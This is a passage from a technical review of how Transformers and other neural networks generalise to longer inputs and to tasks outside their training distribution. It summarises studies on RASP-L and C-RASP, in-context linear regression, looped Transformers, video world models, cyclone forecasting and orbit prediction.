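RASP-L and the preference for low-degree functions sometimes predict different results. In one test, the target was 1 only if all 20 inputs were 1, and the last five inputs were always 1 in training. The minimum-degree interpolator ignores those five inputs. The Transformer was right on every test case, including those with a 0 among the last five. A single line of RASP-L can search the whole input for a 0, and leaving out the last five positions would make the program longer.

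### A guarantee for rules that count

The conjecture has two weaknesses. Failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists, and even if one exists, training may not find it. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied an idealised learner. For each length n, the learner considers all Transformers that are right on every input up to length n/2 and chooses one that is almost as simple as possible, judged by its layers, numerical precision, weight sizes and attention between distant positions. They proved that if a suitable program for the task exists, then for all large enough n the chosen Transformer is right on every input up to length n.

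The proof works by elimination. A program that is right at every length has a fixed complexity, so the learner never has to choose a much more complex one. Only finitely many algorithms are that simple. Each wrong one makes a mistake at some length, and the learner rejects it once the training inputs are that long, so eventually only correct algorithms remain.

Programs in a language called C-RASP are suitable. They count the positions so far that meet some condition, then add, subtract and compare the counts. They can also refer to positions a fixed distance back and to repeating patterns such as every second position. A program can find which of two symbols is more common by comparing their counts. It can check that brackets balance by confirming that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and that, reading from left to right, closing brackets never outnumber opening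 ones.

Huang and colleagues proved that the Transformers covered by the guarantee can neither copy arbitrary strings nor add n-digit numbers. Suppose Alice sees the first N symbols of an input and Bob sees the next N. For any one of these Transformers, Bob can complete the computation for his half using a message from Alice whose length grows only as log N. But if the strings are binary, Bob needs about N bits from Alice to check whether his half repeats hers, so any such Transformer fails once N is large enough. This argument does not rule out parity, because Alice needs to send only one bit, but a separate proof shows that no C-RASP program can compute parity.

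The predictions held up well in experiments. Huang and colleagues trained Transformers on inputs up to length 50 and tested them up to 150. The tasks included 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of these and proved that none exist for the other four. Transformers generalised to lengths 101–150 on the 13 and failed on the four. One of the failures looks trivial: the network has to track whether the last symbol other than "e" was a "b". (Huang and colleagues chose training settings partly by performance on inputs up to length 100, so the lengths above 100 provide the cleaner test.)

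The guarantee does not specify how long the training inputs must be. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reports that no algorithm can calculate this length for C-RASP programs in general. For a version with limited numerical precision, the bound is exponential, so the required inputs may be too long to train on. The paper also derives a polynomial bound in terms of compressed strings. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension to tasks whose vocabulary grows with their length. Labelled addition is such a task if every digit needs its own label.

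### Stored fragments

Zhou and colleagues were partly answering a more pessimistic paper, *Faith and Fate* (2023), in which Dziri, Lu and colleagues argued that Transformers solve multi-step problems by matching fragments seen in training. Dziri and Lu's team trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications of up to 3 by 3 and 4 by 2 digits. The model was almost perfect on new problems of the same sizes, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. Training it to write out the steps did not fix this. They also ran 420,000 training steps, at a cost of $50,000, and saw no grokking.

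Dziri and colleagues treated each multiplication as a network of small calculations. In 7 × 49, for example, 7 × 9 = 63 gives a final digit of 3 and a carry of 6, and adding the carry to 7 × 4 = 28 gives 34. They attributed the model's correct answers partly to training examples that contained the same small calculations. Wrong answers could still contain correct digits, since the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. Errors also accumulate. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time.

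Hu and colleagues looked for fragment matching by removing training examples. They trained GPT-2 to add numbers from 0 to 99, leaving out a square of 441 pairs around 50 + 50. The model behaved as if it were predicting from nearby training examples, doing well near the edges of the square but failing in the middle. The failures disappeared when the square was half as wide, and the model reached 100% when they held out a random 30% of pairs instead.

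When GPT-2 wrote out its working, it failed on a different set of sums. It could add 42 and 43 but not 47 and 48, which needs the step 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column. That step never appeared in the training data, because the missing square contained every sum with a 4 in both tens places and the units column never receives a carry. Hu and colleagues concluded that the model was reciting steps it had seen, but a pupil who had learned column addition only from examples, without knowing how to count on by one, would also get stuck there. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the model handles single steps missing from the data than of whether it can repeat a step it knows.

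Stating the rule helped models add longer numbers. Hu and colleagues put a short program for column addition into the input and trained models to quote each line as they carried it out. After training on sums of up to 5 digits, Llama-2-7B scored about 91% on 9-digit sums, compared with less than 40% when it only wrote out its working. GPT-3.5 scored above 95% on 12-digit sums after only 100 training examples, though its pretraining probably helped a lot, since it could already add some very long numbers. The models always chose the right line of the program but sometimes made copying errors, such as deleting two digits from a list instead of one.

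The drop in accuracy was also smaller in a stronger model. After training on base-9 addition with a large square of problems left out, GPT-3.5 still scored 97.5% on problems inside that square, compared with almost 100% after training on a random selection. All the models in these two papers date from 2023 or earlier.

### Reusing the same layers

A looped Transformer sends its output back through the same layers, so it can take more steps on longer inputs without more weights. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) adds a loop to RASP-L, which allows short programs for copying, parity and addition. It reports that looped Transformers do better on longer inputs than earlier methods when the number of passes depends on the difficulty of the problem. In *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones* (2025), a looped network also did better than an ordinary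 one on test sequences of up to 17 symbols from an artificial language.

Looping alone does not ensure that a network can handle deeper or longer inputs than it trained on. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) describes standard looped Transformers that learned to evaluate nested expressions with one or two levels of brackets. Their accuracy fell towards chance on deeper nesting, even though the experimenters supplied the depth. Looped networks also need a way to determine when to stop. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) studies this problem by training networks on binary sums of fewer than 20 digits and testing them on sums of up to 60.

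*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) examines how two looped designs work on longer inputs and why they eventually fail. In the main task, the input names a starting point and a list of relations to follow, as in "Ann, mother, employer". The training examples contained up to 11 relations, and their labels gave only the final answer.

In the first design, one fixed position holds the current person or thing. On each pass, the network finds the next relation in the list and updates that position. With 14 relations, Liang and colleagues could still read every intermediate result from that position without error.

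They also found how this network keeps its place in the list. The internal state of each relation includes a component that changes once the network has used that relation. On inputs of length 20, they gave the 14th relation the state it would normally have after use. The network then skipped it, and accuracy on that step fell to 9.4%. Adding back the component for an unused relation returned accuracy to 93.8%, its level without interference. They had measured this component only at positions 5 to 11, so the network was using the same mechanism at a position beyond its training range.

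In the second design, each relation's position combines that relation with the result from the previous position. Within the training range, the network gave the correct intermediate results peak probabilities of about 0.95 to 1.00. For the 12th and 13th steps, just beyond that range, the probabilities were 0.90 to 0.92.

Both designs fail on much longer inputs. In the first, the stored result and the signals that mark its place in the list deteriorate. In the second, the results become less reliable as they move along. Neither network corrects many of its own errors, so a mistake at one step usually affects later steps. Some correct answers also came from shortcuts that left no clear internal record of every intermediate result, so accuracy on longer inputs alone does not show that a network repeated the rule at each step.

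## Learning the family of functions from many tasks

Looped networks can repeat a rule because their designers made every pass use the same layers. A network can also learn which family of functions to expect by training on many tasks from that family. In an in-context learning experiment, the network reads a few input–output examples of one task, followed by a new input, and predicts the missing output without changing its weights. The task differs from one training prompt to the next, as the invented languages did in Lake and Baroni's experiment, so learning what the tasks have in common helps more than memorising any one of them.

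The training tasks have to contain enough information to identify the family of functions, and the examples in the prompt have to contain enough to identify one function in that family.

### Linear tasks in a prompt

The most common test uses linear functions, y = w·x plus noise, where x is a list of d inputs and the task vector w is a list of d coefficients. Each prompt has its own w. Each input is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

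Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, analyse a simplified Transformer with a single layer of linear attention, which omits the normalisation step of ordinary attention. After ideal training, its prediction for a new input x has the form

x·(Aĉ), where ĉ is the average of y × x over the examples in the prompt,

and A is a matrix that training determines. As the prompt gets longer, ĉ approaches w. The first entry of ĉ, for example, averages the output times the first input. The first coefficient contributes itself times the square of a standard normal number, which averages 1, and the contributions of the other coefficients average out to 0.

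In a finite prompt, ĉ also contains random error in every direction. The best A therefore shrinks each direction according to how much the training tasks vary along it. If the training prompts contain n examples, and the squared component of w along some principal direction averages λ, the best weight on that direction is

nλ / ((n + 1)λ + T + σ²),

where T is the sum of λ over all the directions and σ² is the variance of the noise. A direction that no training task uses has λ = 0 and gets a weight of 0. With long enough prompts, every other direction gets a weight close to 1. A then keeps the part of ĉ that lies in the span of the training tasks, which is the set of all vectors that we can make by scaling and adding them, and deletes the rest.

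### Two new tasks in three dimensions

Suppose that d = 3 and that half of the training task vectors have the form (a, 0, 0) and half have the form (0, b, 0), with a and b standard normal. Without noise, the formula gives the first two directions a weight of n/(n + 3) and the third a weight of 0.

No training task had two non-zero coefficients, so the task (1, 1, 0) lies outside the training support. The model still solves it when prompts are long, because the average ĉ approaches (1, 1, 0), the matrix leaves that vector unchanged, and the prediction is x₁ + x₂.

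For the task (1, 1, 1), ĉ approaches (1, 1, 1), but the matrix deletes the third entry. The model again predicts x₁ + x₂ when the answer is x₁ + x₂ + x₃. The error is x₃, so the mean squared error is 1, and longer prompts don't reduce it.

The prompt does contain the missing information, since ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear function, would recover (1, 1, 1) exactly from three noise-free examples. The model ignores the third entry of ĉ because that entry was pure error in every training task. A network with one hidden layer can similarly learn to ignore inputs that don't affect its target, but here the model ignores a direction in the space of tasks.

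The training tasks form a cross, like the first row and column of the additive table. The model can fill in the rest of the plane because its prediction is linear in ĉ. If its predictions are correct for (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), they must also be correct for the sum of the two. A full-size Transformer doesn't have this constraint, so experiments are needed to find out whether it behaves in the same way.

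### Inside and outside the span

Kwon and colleagues prove the general version for training tasks drawn equally often from K perpendicular subspaces, each with r dimensions. (A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin.) They test on new subspaces that lie at an angle between the training ones. As the prompts get longer, the mean squared error approaches σ², the unavoidable noise, at every angle. It exceeds σ² by less than δ if the prompts contain more than

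(r/δ − 1)(K(r + σ²) + 1)

examples, with test prompts at least as long as training prompts. In the three-dimensional example, an excess error below 0.01 takes more than 297 examples. With two subspaces of five dimensions each, it takes 5,489. The linear model is thus a very inefficient learner even where it succeeds.

When all the training tasks come from a single subspace and the test subspace tilts away from it by an angle θ, the error approaches r sin²θ + σ² instead. With r = 5 and no noise, this is 1.25 at 30° and 5 at 90°, where the model does no better than always answering 0. A second paper, *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026), proves the same for tasks that tilt out of the combined span of two subspaces. If that span has q dimensions, the error approaches q sin²θ + σ².

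In both papers, a small GPT-2 model behaved much like the linear one. Its tasks had 20 coefficients, and the training tasks came from two five-dimensional subspaces. With prompts of up to 150 examples, its error was close to 0 at every angle between the subspaces. When the test tasks tilted out of the subspaces' span, its error approached the value in the theorem, although nothing in its design forces it to ignore directions outside the span. Kwon and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of in-context learning, but the experiments only show what happens when every training task leaves those directions out.

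The same pattern appeared with curves. Kwon and colleagues trained GPT-2 on prompts that each contained a multiple of cos(πx), cos(2πx) or cos(3πx), but never a mixture. The model then predicted mixtures of the three with little error. A model trained only on multiples of cos(πx) became less accurate as the other two cosines contributed more. The result was the same for Hermite polynomials, another standard set of building blocks for functions. These functions are curved in x but linear in their coefficients, so the projection argument plausibly applies to them too.

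Varied tasks can also speed up training. In-context learners often make no progress for a long time and then improve suddenly, and this plateau can be shorter when they train on several kinds of function. Kwon and colleagues explain this using a linear model trained on tasks drawn from two eight-dimensional subspaces that share four directions. The shared directions occur in every task and each of the others in half of them, so the shared ones receive twice the training signal. The model learns these first and then quickly learns the rest. It converged sooner than the same model trained on tasks spread evenly over all 12 directions. The theory predicts no gain when the subspaces share no directions.

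### Training on part of a sphere

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) restricted the training tasks differently. Each task was defined by a vector of ten coefficients with length 1, so the full set of tasks formed a sphere. They trained each Transformer only on a cap of this sphere, made up of the tasks within an angle φ of one chosen vector, the pole. They trained 12 models, with φ from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°, and tested each one on narrow bands of tasks at every distance from the pole.

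Models trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Models trained on caps of about 120° or wider did about equally well over the whole sphere, including on tasks that pointed almost directly away from the pole. With a noise variance of 0.25, this change happened at about 135°.

The share of the sphere that a cap covers doesn't seem to determine the threshold. In ten dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so a 120° cap covers about 94% of it and a 135° cap covers 99%. In three dimensions, a 120° cap covers only 75%, but the switch still came at roughly that angle. Models with two, three and ten layers also switched at about the same point.

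Goddard and colleagues compared their models with the Bayes-optimal estimator, which makes the best possible use of the prompt when the task comes from the cap. This estimator gives no probability to tasks outside the cap, so at best it picks the nearest task inside. For a cap of 120° and a task 175° from the pole, the nearest permitted task is 55° away, so the estimator's squared error is about 0.85. The Transformer's error was close to 0. Even models trained on caps of 45° had some success outside them. The Transformers did better than the estimator outside the cap because they had not fully learned to assume that tasks come from inside it.

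That assumption helps when it is true. With short prompts, models trained on narrow caps had lower error than least squares on tasks from their own cap. Models above the threshold performed much like least squares, except that their error did not fall exactly to 0 after ten noise-free examples.

The number of distinct training tasks matters too. Goddard and colleagues trained another 480 models, varying the number of tasks from 4 to 2,048 as well as the width of the cap. With too few tasks, the models learned the training tasks but could not solve new ones, even inside the cap. With more tasks, they could solve new ones inside the cap, and also outside it if the cap was wide enough.

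Span alone can't explain these results. Even a cap of 15° contains ten task vectors of which none is a combination of the others, so its span is the whole ten-dimensional space. With long enough prompts, the projection formula would predict success everywhere from any cap. (The theorems assume that the tasks centre on zero, which a cap does not.)

The finite length of the prompts explains some of the difference. In the simple linear model with 49 examples, the weight on directions at right angles to the pole rises from 0.23 for a 15° cap to 0.68 at 45° and 0.82 at 90°, then hardly changes. Even the linear model therefore discounts most directions when trained on a narrow cap, but its weights show no switch near 120°. Goddard and colleagues have no theory of the switch and suggest developing one as a next step. They found similar switches at about 135° in a classification task, and at about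 60° or 135° in small nonlinear networks, depending on how they chose the networks' parameters.

### Mixtures of function classes

In 2023, Steve Yadlowsky, Lyric Doshi and Nilesh Tripuraneni trained Transformers on mixtures of function classes and found that the models largely failed on functions outside the mixture, even when the training tasks were diverse. This suggests that a Transformer uses the prompt to select among the function classes it was trained on.

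Goddard and colleagues reply that the outcome may depend on how the new tasks differ from the old ones. They cite a 2025 paper by Hill, Eyre and Creager, in which Transformers failed on linear tasks at right angles to every training task. The projection formula predicts this failure, because such tasks have no component in the span of the training tasks. But the tasks outside a 120° cap are closely related to many of the tasks inside it.

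Kwon and colleagues draw a different distinction, between their own mixtures, which consist of directions within a single space of functions, and the mixtures of separate classes that gave the pessimistic results. New members of a single space can be sums of old ones, as with the cosines. Neither reply shows a Transformer succeeding on a function outside every class in a mixture of separate classes, so the original result stands for that case.

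Ahuja and Lopez-Paz found in 2023 that Transformers failed when the distribution of the inputs x changed but the tasks did not. Goddard and colleagues suspected that the training inputs had been too uniform. When they varied the range of training inputs, they saw a switch towards better generalisation, though it was noisy.

### Getting from one task to another

Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks*, try to extrapolate to tasks outside the training range by learning how one task transforms into another. They build on the method of Netanyahu and colleagues, which represents a new input as a familiar anchor plus a familiar difference. Their Relational Task Extrapolator (RTE) adapts this method by using a whole task as the anchor.

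Suppose a learner is trained on the paths of cannonballs fired at speeds from 30 to 60 and has to predict the path of one fired at 65. RTE uses the path at 60 as the anchor and applies a speed change of +5, which occurred often between pairs of training paths.

RTE trains a network on pairs of known tasks. The network receives an input, the first task (the anchor) and the difference between the two tasks, and learns to predict the second task's output. At test time, RTE has only a few examples of the new task. For tasks that vary continuously, it converts these examples into a list of numbers called an embedding, chooses the training task with the closest embedding as the anchor, and uses the difference between the two embeddings. For tasks built from discrete parts, a second network proposes pairs of anchor and difference, and RTE keeps the pair that best fits the examples.

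The next table gives the mean squared errors on functions whose parameters lie outside the training range. "Direct" means an ordinary network that predicts each task separately.

| Type of function | Direct | Direct, given the true parameters | RTE | RTE, given the true parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 120,000 | 118,000 | 733 | 1,140 |
| Cubic | 2.86 | 3.24 | 1.53 | 0.96 |
| Sine wave with a trend | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.051 | 0.055 |
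| Triangular wave with a trend | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.048 | 0.094 |
| Exponential | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.80 | 1.13 |

Giving the direct network the true parameters hardly helped. These identified the task, but the network could not extend what it had learned to parameters of that size. RTE improved on it for every type, though by very different amounts.

RTE can also take several steps, each similar in size to a change it saw in training, but its error grew quickly with the number of steps. On cubics, its error was 4.83 after three steps and 32.26 after four, compared with 25.72 and 108.63 for the direct network. On exponentials, its error after four steps was 391, not much better than the direct network's 464.

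Gains were smaller for tasks with discrete parts. On polynomials one degree higher than any in training, RTE reduced the error from 0.58 to 0.37, while a version given the correct anchor and change reached 0.05. On new combinations of known functions, such as a sine applied to a polynomial, RTE reduced the error from 0.39 to 0.29, while the version given the correct parts reached 0.11. Much of the remaining error therefore comes from choosing the wrong parts.

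Ousherovitch and Wang also fine-tuned language models to use anchors. In one task, the models had to compute the parity of a hidden subset of the input digits. They were trained on subsets of two to five digits and tested on subsets of six. Parity over six digits is parity over five of them, reversed if the sixth is 1, so a five-digit task can serve as the anchor. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 52.9%, close to guessing, and RTE scored 66.1%. With the correct anchor, the score was 100%, so the model could apply the extra step but often failed to find the right anchor.

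The other task was to work out a chain of two text operations, such as mirroring a word and then removing its vowels. RTE solved 45.3% of new chains. An ordinary model scored 19.8%, or 30.2% when it reasoned in writing and took a majority vote over 16 attempts. With the correct operations, the score was 76.0%.

RTE needs a lot of supervision in training. For tasks with discrete parts, the experimenters label which tasks are built from which others. These labels supply some of the structure that RTE would otherwise have to learn. In the text experiment, it still scored 41.7% when it had to infer three quarters of the labels. RTE also can't generalise to a task that requires a kind of change absent from its training.

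### How people learn types of function

Psychologists have studied the same problem in people. *Generalizing Functions in Sparse Domains* (León-Villagrá and Lucas, 2019) reports that earlier experiments found people learn straight lines quickly, struggle with cyclic patterns, and tend to extrapolate along rising straight lines.

People can also extrapolate when the data don't determine the function. In *Superspace extrapolation reveals inductive biases in function learning*, Lucas, Sterling and Kemp (2012) showed participants two horizontal bars whose lengths, x and y, ranged from 0 to 1, and asked them to set the length of a third. The 40 training examples all lay on one line through the square of possible inputs. Participants then made predictions across the whole square without feedback.

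When the task was to average x and y, for instance, all 40 examples lay on a line rising at 67.5°. The function 0.5 + 0.71(y − 0.5), which ignores x, fits them just as well as the average does. The two functions differ away from the line. At x = 1 and y = 0, the average is 0.5 and the alternative gives about 0.15. Since the examples fit both functions equally well, any preference for the average has to come from the learner.

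Other participants learned a version of each function rotated by a quarter turn, which usually replaced one bar's length with the empty space beside it. The table shows the average absolute error on the test points.

| Function | Error | Rotated version | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.039 | 1 − y | 0.055 |
| (x + y)/2 | 0.071 | (x + 1 − y)/2 | 0.151 |
| xy | 0.092 | x(1 − y) | 0.140 |
| \|x − y\| | 0.123 | \|x + y − 1\| | 0.247 |
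| max(x, y) | 0.046 | max(x, 1 − y) | 0.130 |

For every unrotated function, most participants' answers matched the true function more closely than any alternative that Lucas and colleagues considered. Many could also state the rule, such as "the larger of the two values". Rotation made all but the simplest function significantly harder. A learner that relied on distance to the training examples would find both versions equally hard, because rotation preserves distances. Participants seem to have come to the task already knowing a limited set of function families, which included the maximum and the difference but not their rotated forms. They also learned the training examples less well for several rotated functions, so some of the added difficulty arose before they had to extrapolate.

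Lucas and colleagues reproduced most of these answers with a Bayesian model that weighs a list of simple families against a general preference for smooth curves. However, they added the difference, maximum and product families to the model because those functions were in the experiment. The fit therefore shows that such a list can account for the answers, but not how people acquire one.

León-Villagrá and Lucas tested whether people can learn a type of function from a few examples. Each of 99 participants practised extending three scatterplots of the same type (linear, periodic or jagged). They then saw three new points, which were the same for everyone, and chose among six ways to continue them, two of each type.

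About 35% of participants chose the exact version they had trained on, compared with 17% expected by chance. Among those trained on rising lines, 44% chose the rising line, and among those trained on falling lines, 53% chose the falling one. Of 50 people with no training, 10% chose the rising line and none chose the falling one. The effect on periodic patterns is harder to judge, because half of those trained on the faster wave chose it, but so did 30% of the untrained group.

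These participants needed three datasets, whereas Goddard and colleagues trained each Transformer on about 7 million prompts. This comparison overstates how quickly people learn, because the participants already knew what lines and waves look like and only had to recognise which type was in use.

In a final experiment, 91 people went through the same training and then placed 30 points themselves instead of choosing a pattern. León-Villagrá and Lucas used a statistical model to guess each person's training type from these points. It was right for 22 of 30 people trained on jagged patterns and 17 of 30 trained on periodic ones, well above the one in three expected by chance. It was right for only 10 of 31 people trained on lines, although judged by eye, their points seemed to follow the slopes they had learned. Small wobbles in a hand-placed line may be enough to make a more flexible type fit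 better.

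## Tests on physical systems with known laws

When a model fails in a new region, it may have learned the wrong rule, or the rule itself may have changed. Testing on physical systems largely rules out the second explanation, because a ball moving at speed 6 obeys the same laws as one moving at speed 4. The fourth premise of the argument from structure therefore holds, and a simulator can compute the right answer at any speed.

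### Balls faster and slower than any in training

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues trained video generators on videos of simulated balls. In the simplest task, a ball crossed a square world 10 units wide at constant speed. The network received the first three frames of a 32-frame video and had to generate the rest. Training speeds ran from 1 to 4 and radii from 0.7 to 1.5. The test balls were outside the training range in speed (0 to 0.8 or 4.5 to 6), radius (0.3 to 0.6 or 1.5 to 2), or both.

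Predicting the ball's motion is the straight-line problem again, because three frames show where the ball is and how far it moves between frames. A network with 310 million parameters, trained on 3 million videos, had an average velocity error of 0.012 on new videos within the training ranges. Even measuring velocities from the true videos gives an error of 0.010. Outside the training ranges, the network's error was 0.427.

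More training data did not reliably reduce errors outside the training ranges. A network with about 90 million parameters had errors there of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 after training on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos. The pattern was the same for collisions and thrown balls. Stable Video Diffusion, a generator pretrained on internet videos, did worse after further training on the constant-speed task, with errors of 0.051 inside the ranges and 0.908 outside.

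The failures often looked like copying from the training data. In one test, the training speeds ran from 1 to 1.25 and from 3.75 to 4. When the first frames showed a ball at a speed in between, the generated ball tended to slow down or speed up towards one of those ranges. When the gap between the ranges was narrower, the network mostly kept the right speed. For collisions, Kang and colleagues left square blocks of speed pairs out of the training data. Errors were small for blocks inside the convex hull of the training speeds but large for blocks outside it.

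Other networks were trained on balls moving left or right at speeds of 2.5 to 4. In the videos they generated, some slower balls reversed direction partway through. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network matched these balls most closely to a reversed training video. Velocity alone can't explain this, because a ball moving right at speed 1 differs by 1.5 from the slowest rightward training ball and by 3.5 from the slowest leftward one. If the network does copy similar training examples, the similarity must depend on something other than velocity alone.

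After training on red balls and blue squares, a network turned blue balls into blue squares and red squares into red balls in all 1,400 test cases. It may have kept the colour because it compares pixels. Changing a ball into a square alters only a few pixels at the corners, whereas recolouring it alters all of them. When a ring replaced the square, so that a change of shape also altered many pixels, the network no longer consistently kept the colour.

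The networks did much better with new combinations of familiar objects. In a second simulator, each scene contained a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, such as jars and bars, which fell and collided. Kang and colleagues trained networks on 6, 30 or 60 of the 70 possible sets of four, and ten people judged the networks' videos of ten new sets. They called 67% of the videos physically abnormal when the networks had trained on 6 sets, 18% with 30 and 10% with 60. For sets used in training, the figure was 2–3% in all three cases.

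The number of videos also rose tenfold, from 0.6 to 6 million, so the experiment doesn't fully separate variety from volume. But the network trained on the fewest videos already did well on its own six sets, which suggests that variety mattered more. The measure is less strict than a velocity error, since a video can look plausible and still be wrong.

### Building in the equations of motion

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How the World Evolves*, built a network that does extrapolate on the simulator used for the moving balls. It turns each frame into a short list of positions and sizes, and calculates their velocity and acceleration from the three given frames. A small learned network predicts only how the acceleration changes from one frame to the next. Fixed additions then produce the next acceleration, velocity and position.

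Suppose a ball has fallen a total of 0, 1 and 4 units by the first three frames. Its velocities between frames are 1 and 3, so its acceleration is 2. If the acceleration stays constant, the next velocity is 5, and the ball will have fallen 9 units by the fourth frame. The same additions work for any starting speed.

Li and colleagues trained networks on speeds of 1 to 4 and radii of 0.7 to 1.4. They tested beyond both ends of these ranges, with speeds from 0.05 to 6 and radii from 0.6 to 2. The table gives the average position error over five tasks, for networks trained on one task at a time and for networks trained on all five together.

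| Network | One task, inside | One task, outside | Five tasks, inside | Five tasks, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard video generator | 0.069 | 0.369 | 0.086 | 0.592 |
| Li and colleagues' network | 0.044 | 0.057 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| The same, without the fixed additions | 0.104 | 0.273 | 0.494 | 0.624 |
| The same, with ordinary image features instead of positions | 0.062 | 0.151 | 0.059 | 0.192 |

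The new network has 4 million parameters and the generator 106 million, so size doesn't explain the difference. Much of the new network's success comes from its design, because when a ball rolls at constant speed or falls freely, its acceleration never changes and the learned part only has to output zero. Collisions are a harder test, because the learned part has to supply the sudden change in velocity. The new network's error after a collision was 0.063 inside the training ranges and 0.104 outside them, while the generator's was 0.070 inside and 0.333 outside.

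The advantage was smaller at half the resolution, where, with joint training, the new network's error outside the ranges was 0.114 and the generator's was 0.222. Every figure comes from a single training run. In illustrations, a network trained only on red balls moving right correctly moved a blue square to the left. The network draws each new frame by shifting the pixels of the last given frame, so an unfamiliar colour or shape carries over. Li and colleagues have tested only simple simulated scenes, and their network can't yet represent an object that changes colour.

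Standard generators don't have such constraints. *World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that current video generators capture regularities that accompany physical behaviour, such as objects falling, without enforcing the laws of physics.

### Stronger storms and other oceans

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran a comparable test on real weather. They trained versions of FourCastNet, a neural network for global forecasts, on past weather data with all category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones removed. These versions forecast ordinary weather about as well as a version trained on the full data, but they could not accurately forecast category 5 storms.

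Other versions had training data that lacked strong storms in only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. They showed some skill on category 5 storms in that basin. Their training data still included strong storms elsewhere and other weather in that basin, so only the combination was new. The contrast with the earlier versions resembles that between new speeds and new sets of objects in the video experiments, although the atmosphere is far too complicated for one short formula to give the right answer.

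### Orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts planetary orbits has learned Newton's law of gravity. They trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of positions, each from a different simulated solar system. On new solar systems from the same simulator, the model's predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

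Those predictions are interpolation, and they don't require Newton's law. Kepler's ellipses predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly before Newton explained why the orbits had that shape. Vafa and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the network on a new task, predicting the gravitational force on a planet. This force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them.

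When the model was trained on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the remaining forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and applied symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and none was Newton's. The same search found the correct law each time from the predictions of a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

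Some of this failure may come from missing information. A planet's orbit depends on the sun's mass but hardly on the planet's own mass, so a planet ten times heavier can follow almost the same orbit under ten times the force. The simulation also left out the pull between planets, from which their masses could have been inferred. The comparison model received the masses directly. However, the positions do give each planet's distance from the sun, r, and only two of the five formulas included it.

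A broader test supports the negative result. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 100 small artificial datasets, each with a different linear function of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities as its output. A network that relied on these quantities would give similar outputs for orbits with similar values. The fine-tuned network often gave different outputs for such orbits, and similar outputs for orbits with very different values.

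Experiments with the board game Othello suggest a possible reason. Networks trained to predict moves, and then fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. Training had preserved the distinctions needed to predict the next move. A network trained on orbits may similarly fail to learn forces if it can predict positions without them.

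*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) traces the failure to the training set-up. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, and their network never fully learned how the bins fit together in space. The amount of orbit given to the network also mattered. Networks given a long stretch learned a Kepler-like model based on the orbit's overall shape, while those given only a short stretch learned a Newton-like model based on local forces.

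This makes sense, because a long stretch of orbit is enough to fit an ellipse. From just two positions, the simplest way to find the next is

next position = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²,

and the acceleration comes from the force. Shortening the visible history thus favours the more general law without stating it. *From Kepler to Newton* argues that such biases can contain little knowledge of the law, but that a network can't learn the law without them.

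### Do networks need more varied parts?

Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, propose a different cause. The equations that express physical laws can have solutions that grow, decay or oscillate, whereas an ordinary network repeats one kind of unit. They classify building blocks by the differential equations these satisfy, and argue that a model needs blocks from different classes to extrapolate.

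Their main theorem gives this argument little support. It assumes that one fixed linear differential equation with constant coefficients holds for every building block at every setting of the weights, and no such equation holds for tanh or sigmoid units. The theorem also compares functions only on the interval that contains the data, so it doesn't cover predictions outside it. The written proof also has a gap. It corrects a function to match the data but limits the correction at each point to a tiny amount, which is not enough if the function starts far from the data.

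Dakhmouche and Gorji combined sigmoid networks of different depths. This reduced the mean squared error outside the training data from 1.172 to 0.082 on a sine wave and from 0.218 to 0.149 on a quadratic, but raised it from 0.0018 to 0.0076 on tanh. On electricity data, the error fell from 15.0 to 11.5 over the shortest forecast window, but only from 12.18 to 12.04 over the longest. Their second theorem implies that a sum of sigmoid networks also levels off far from the data, so the gains can't last indefinitely.

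### Networks that recover an equation

Martius and Lampert (2016), in *Extrapolation and learning equations*, built a network from operations like those in physics formulas. Some units in their equation learner (EQL) compute sines, cosines, sigmoids or the product of two numbers, and others pass a number on unchanged. Each layer adds up its inputs with adjustable weights, so a trained network with few active connections can be read as a formula.

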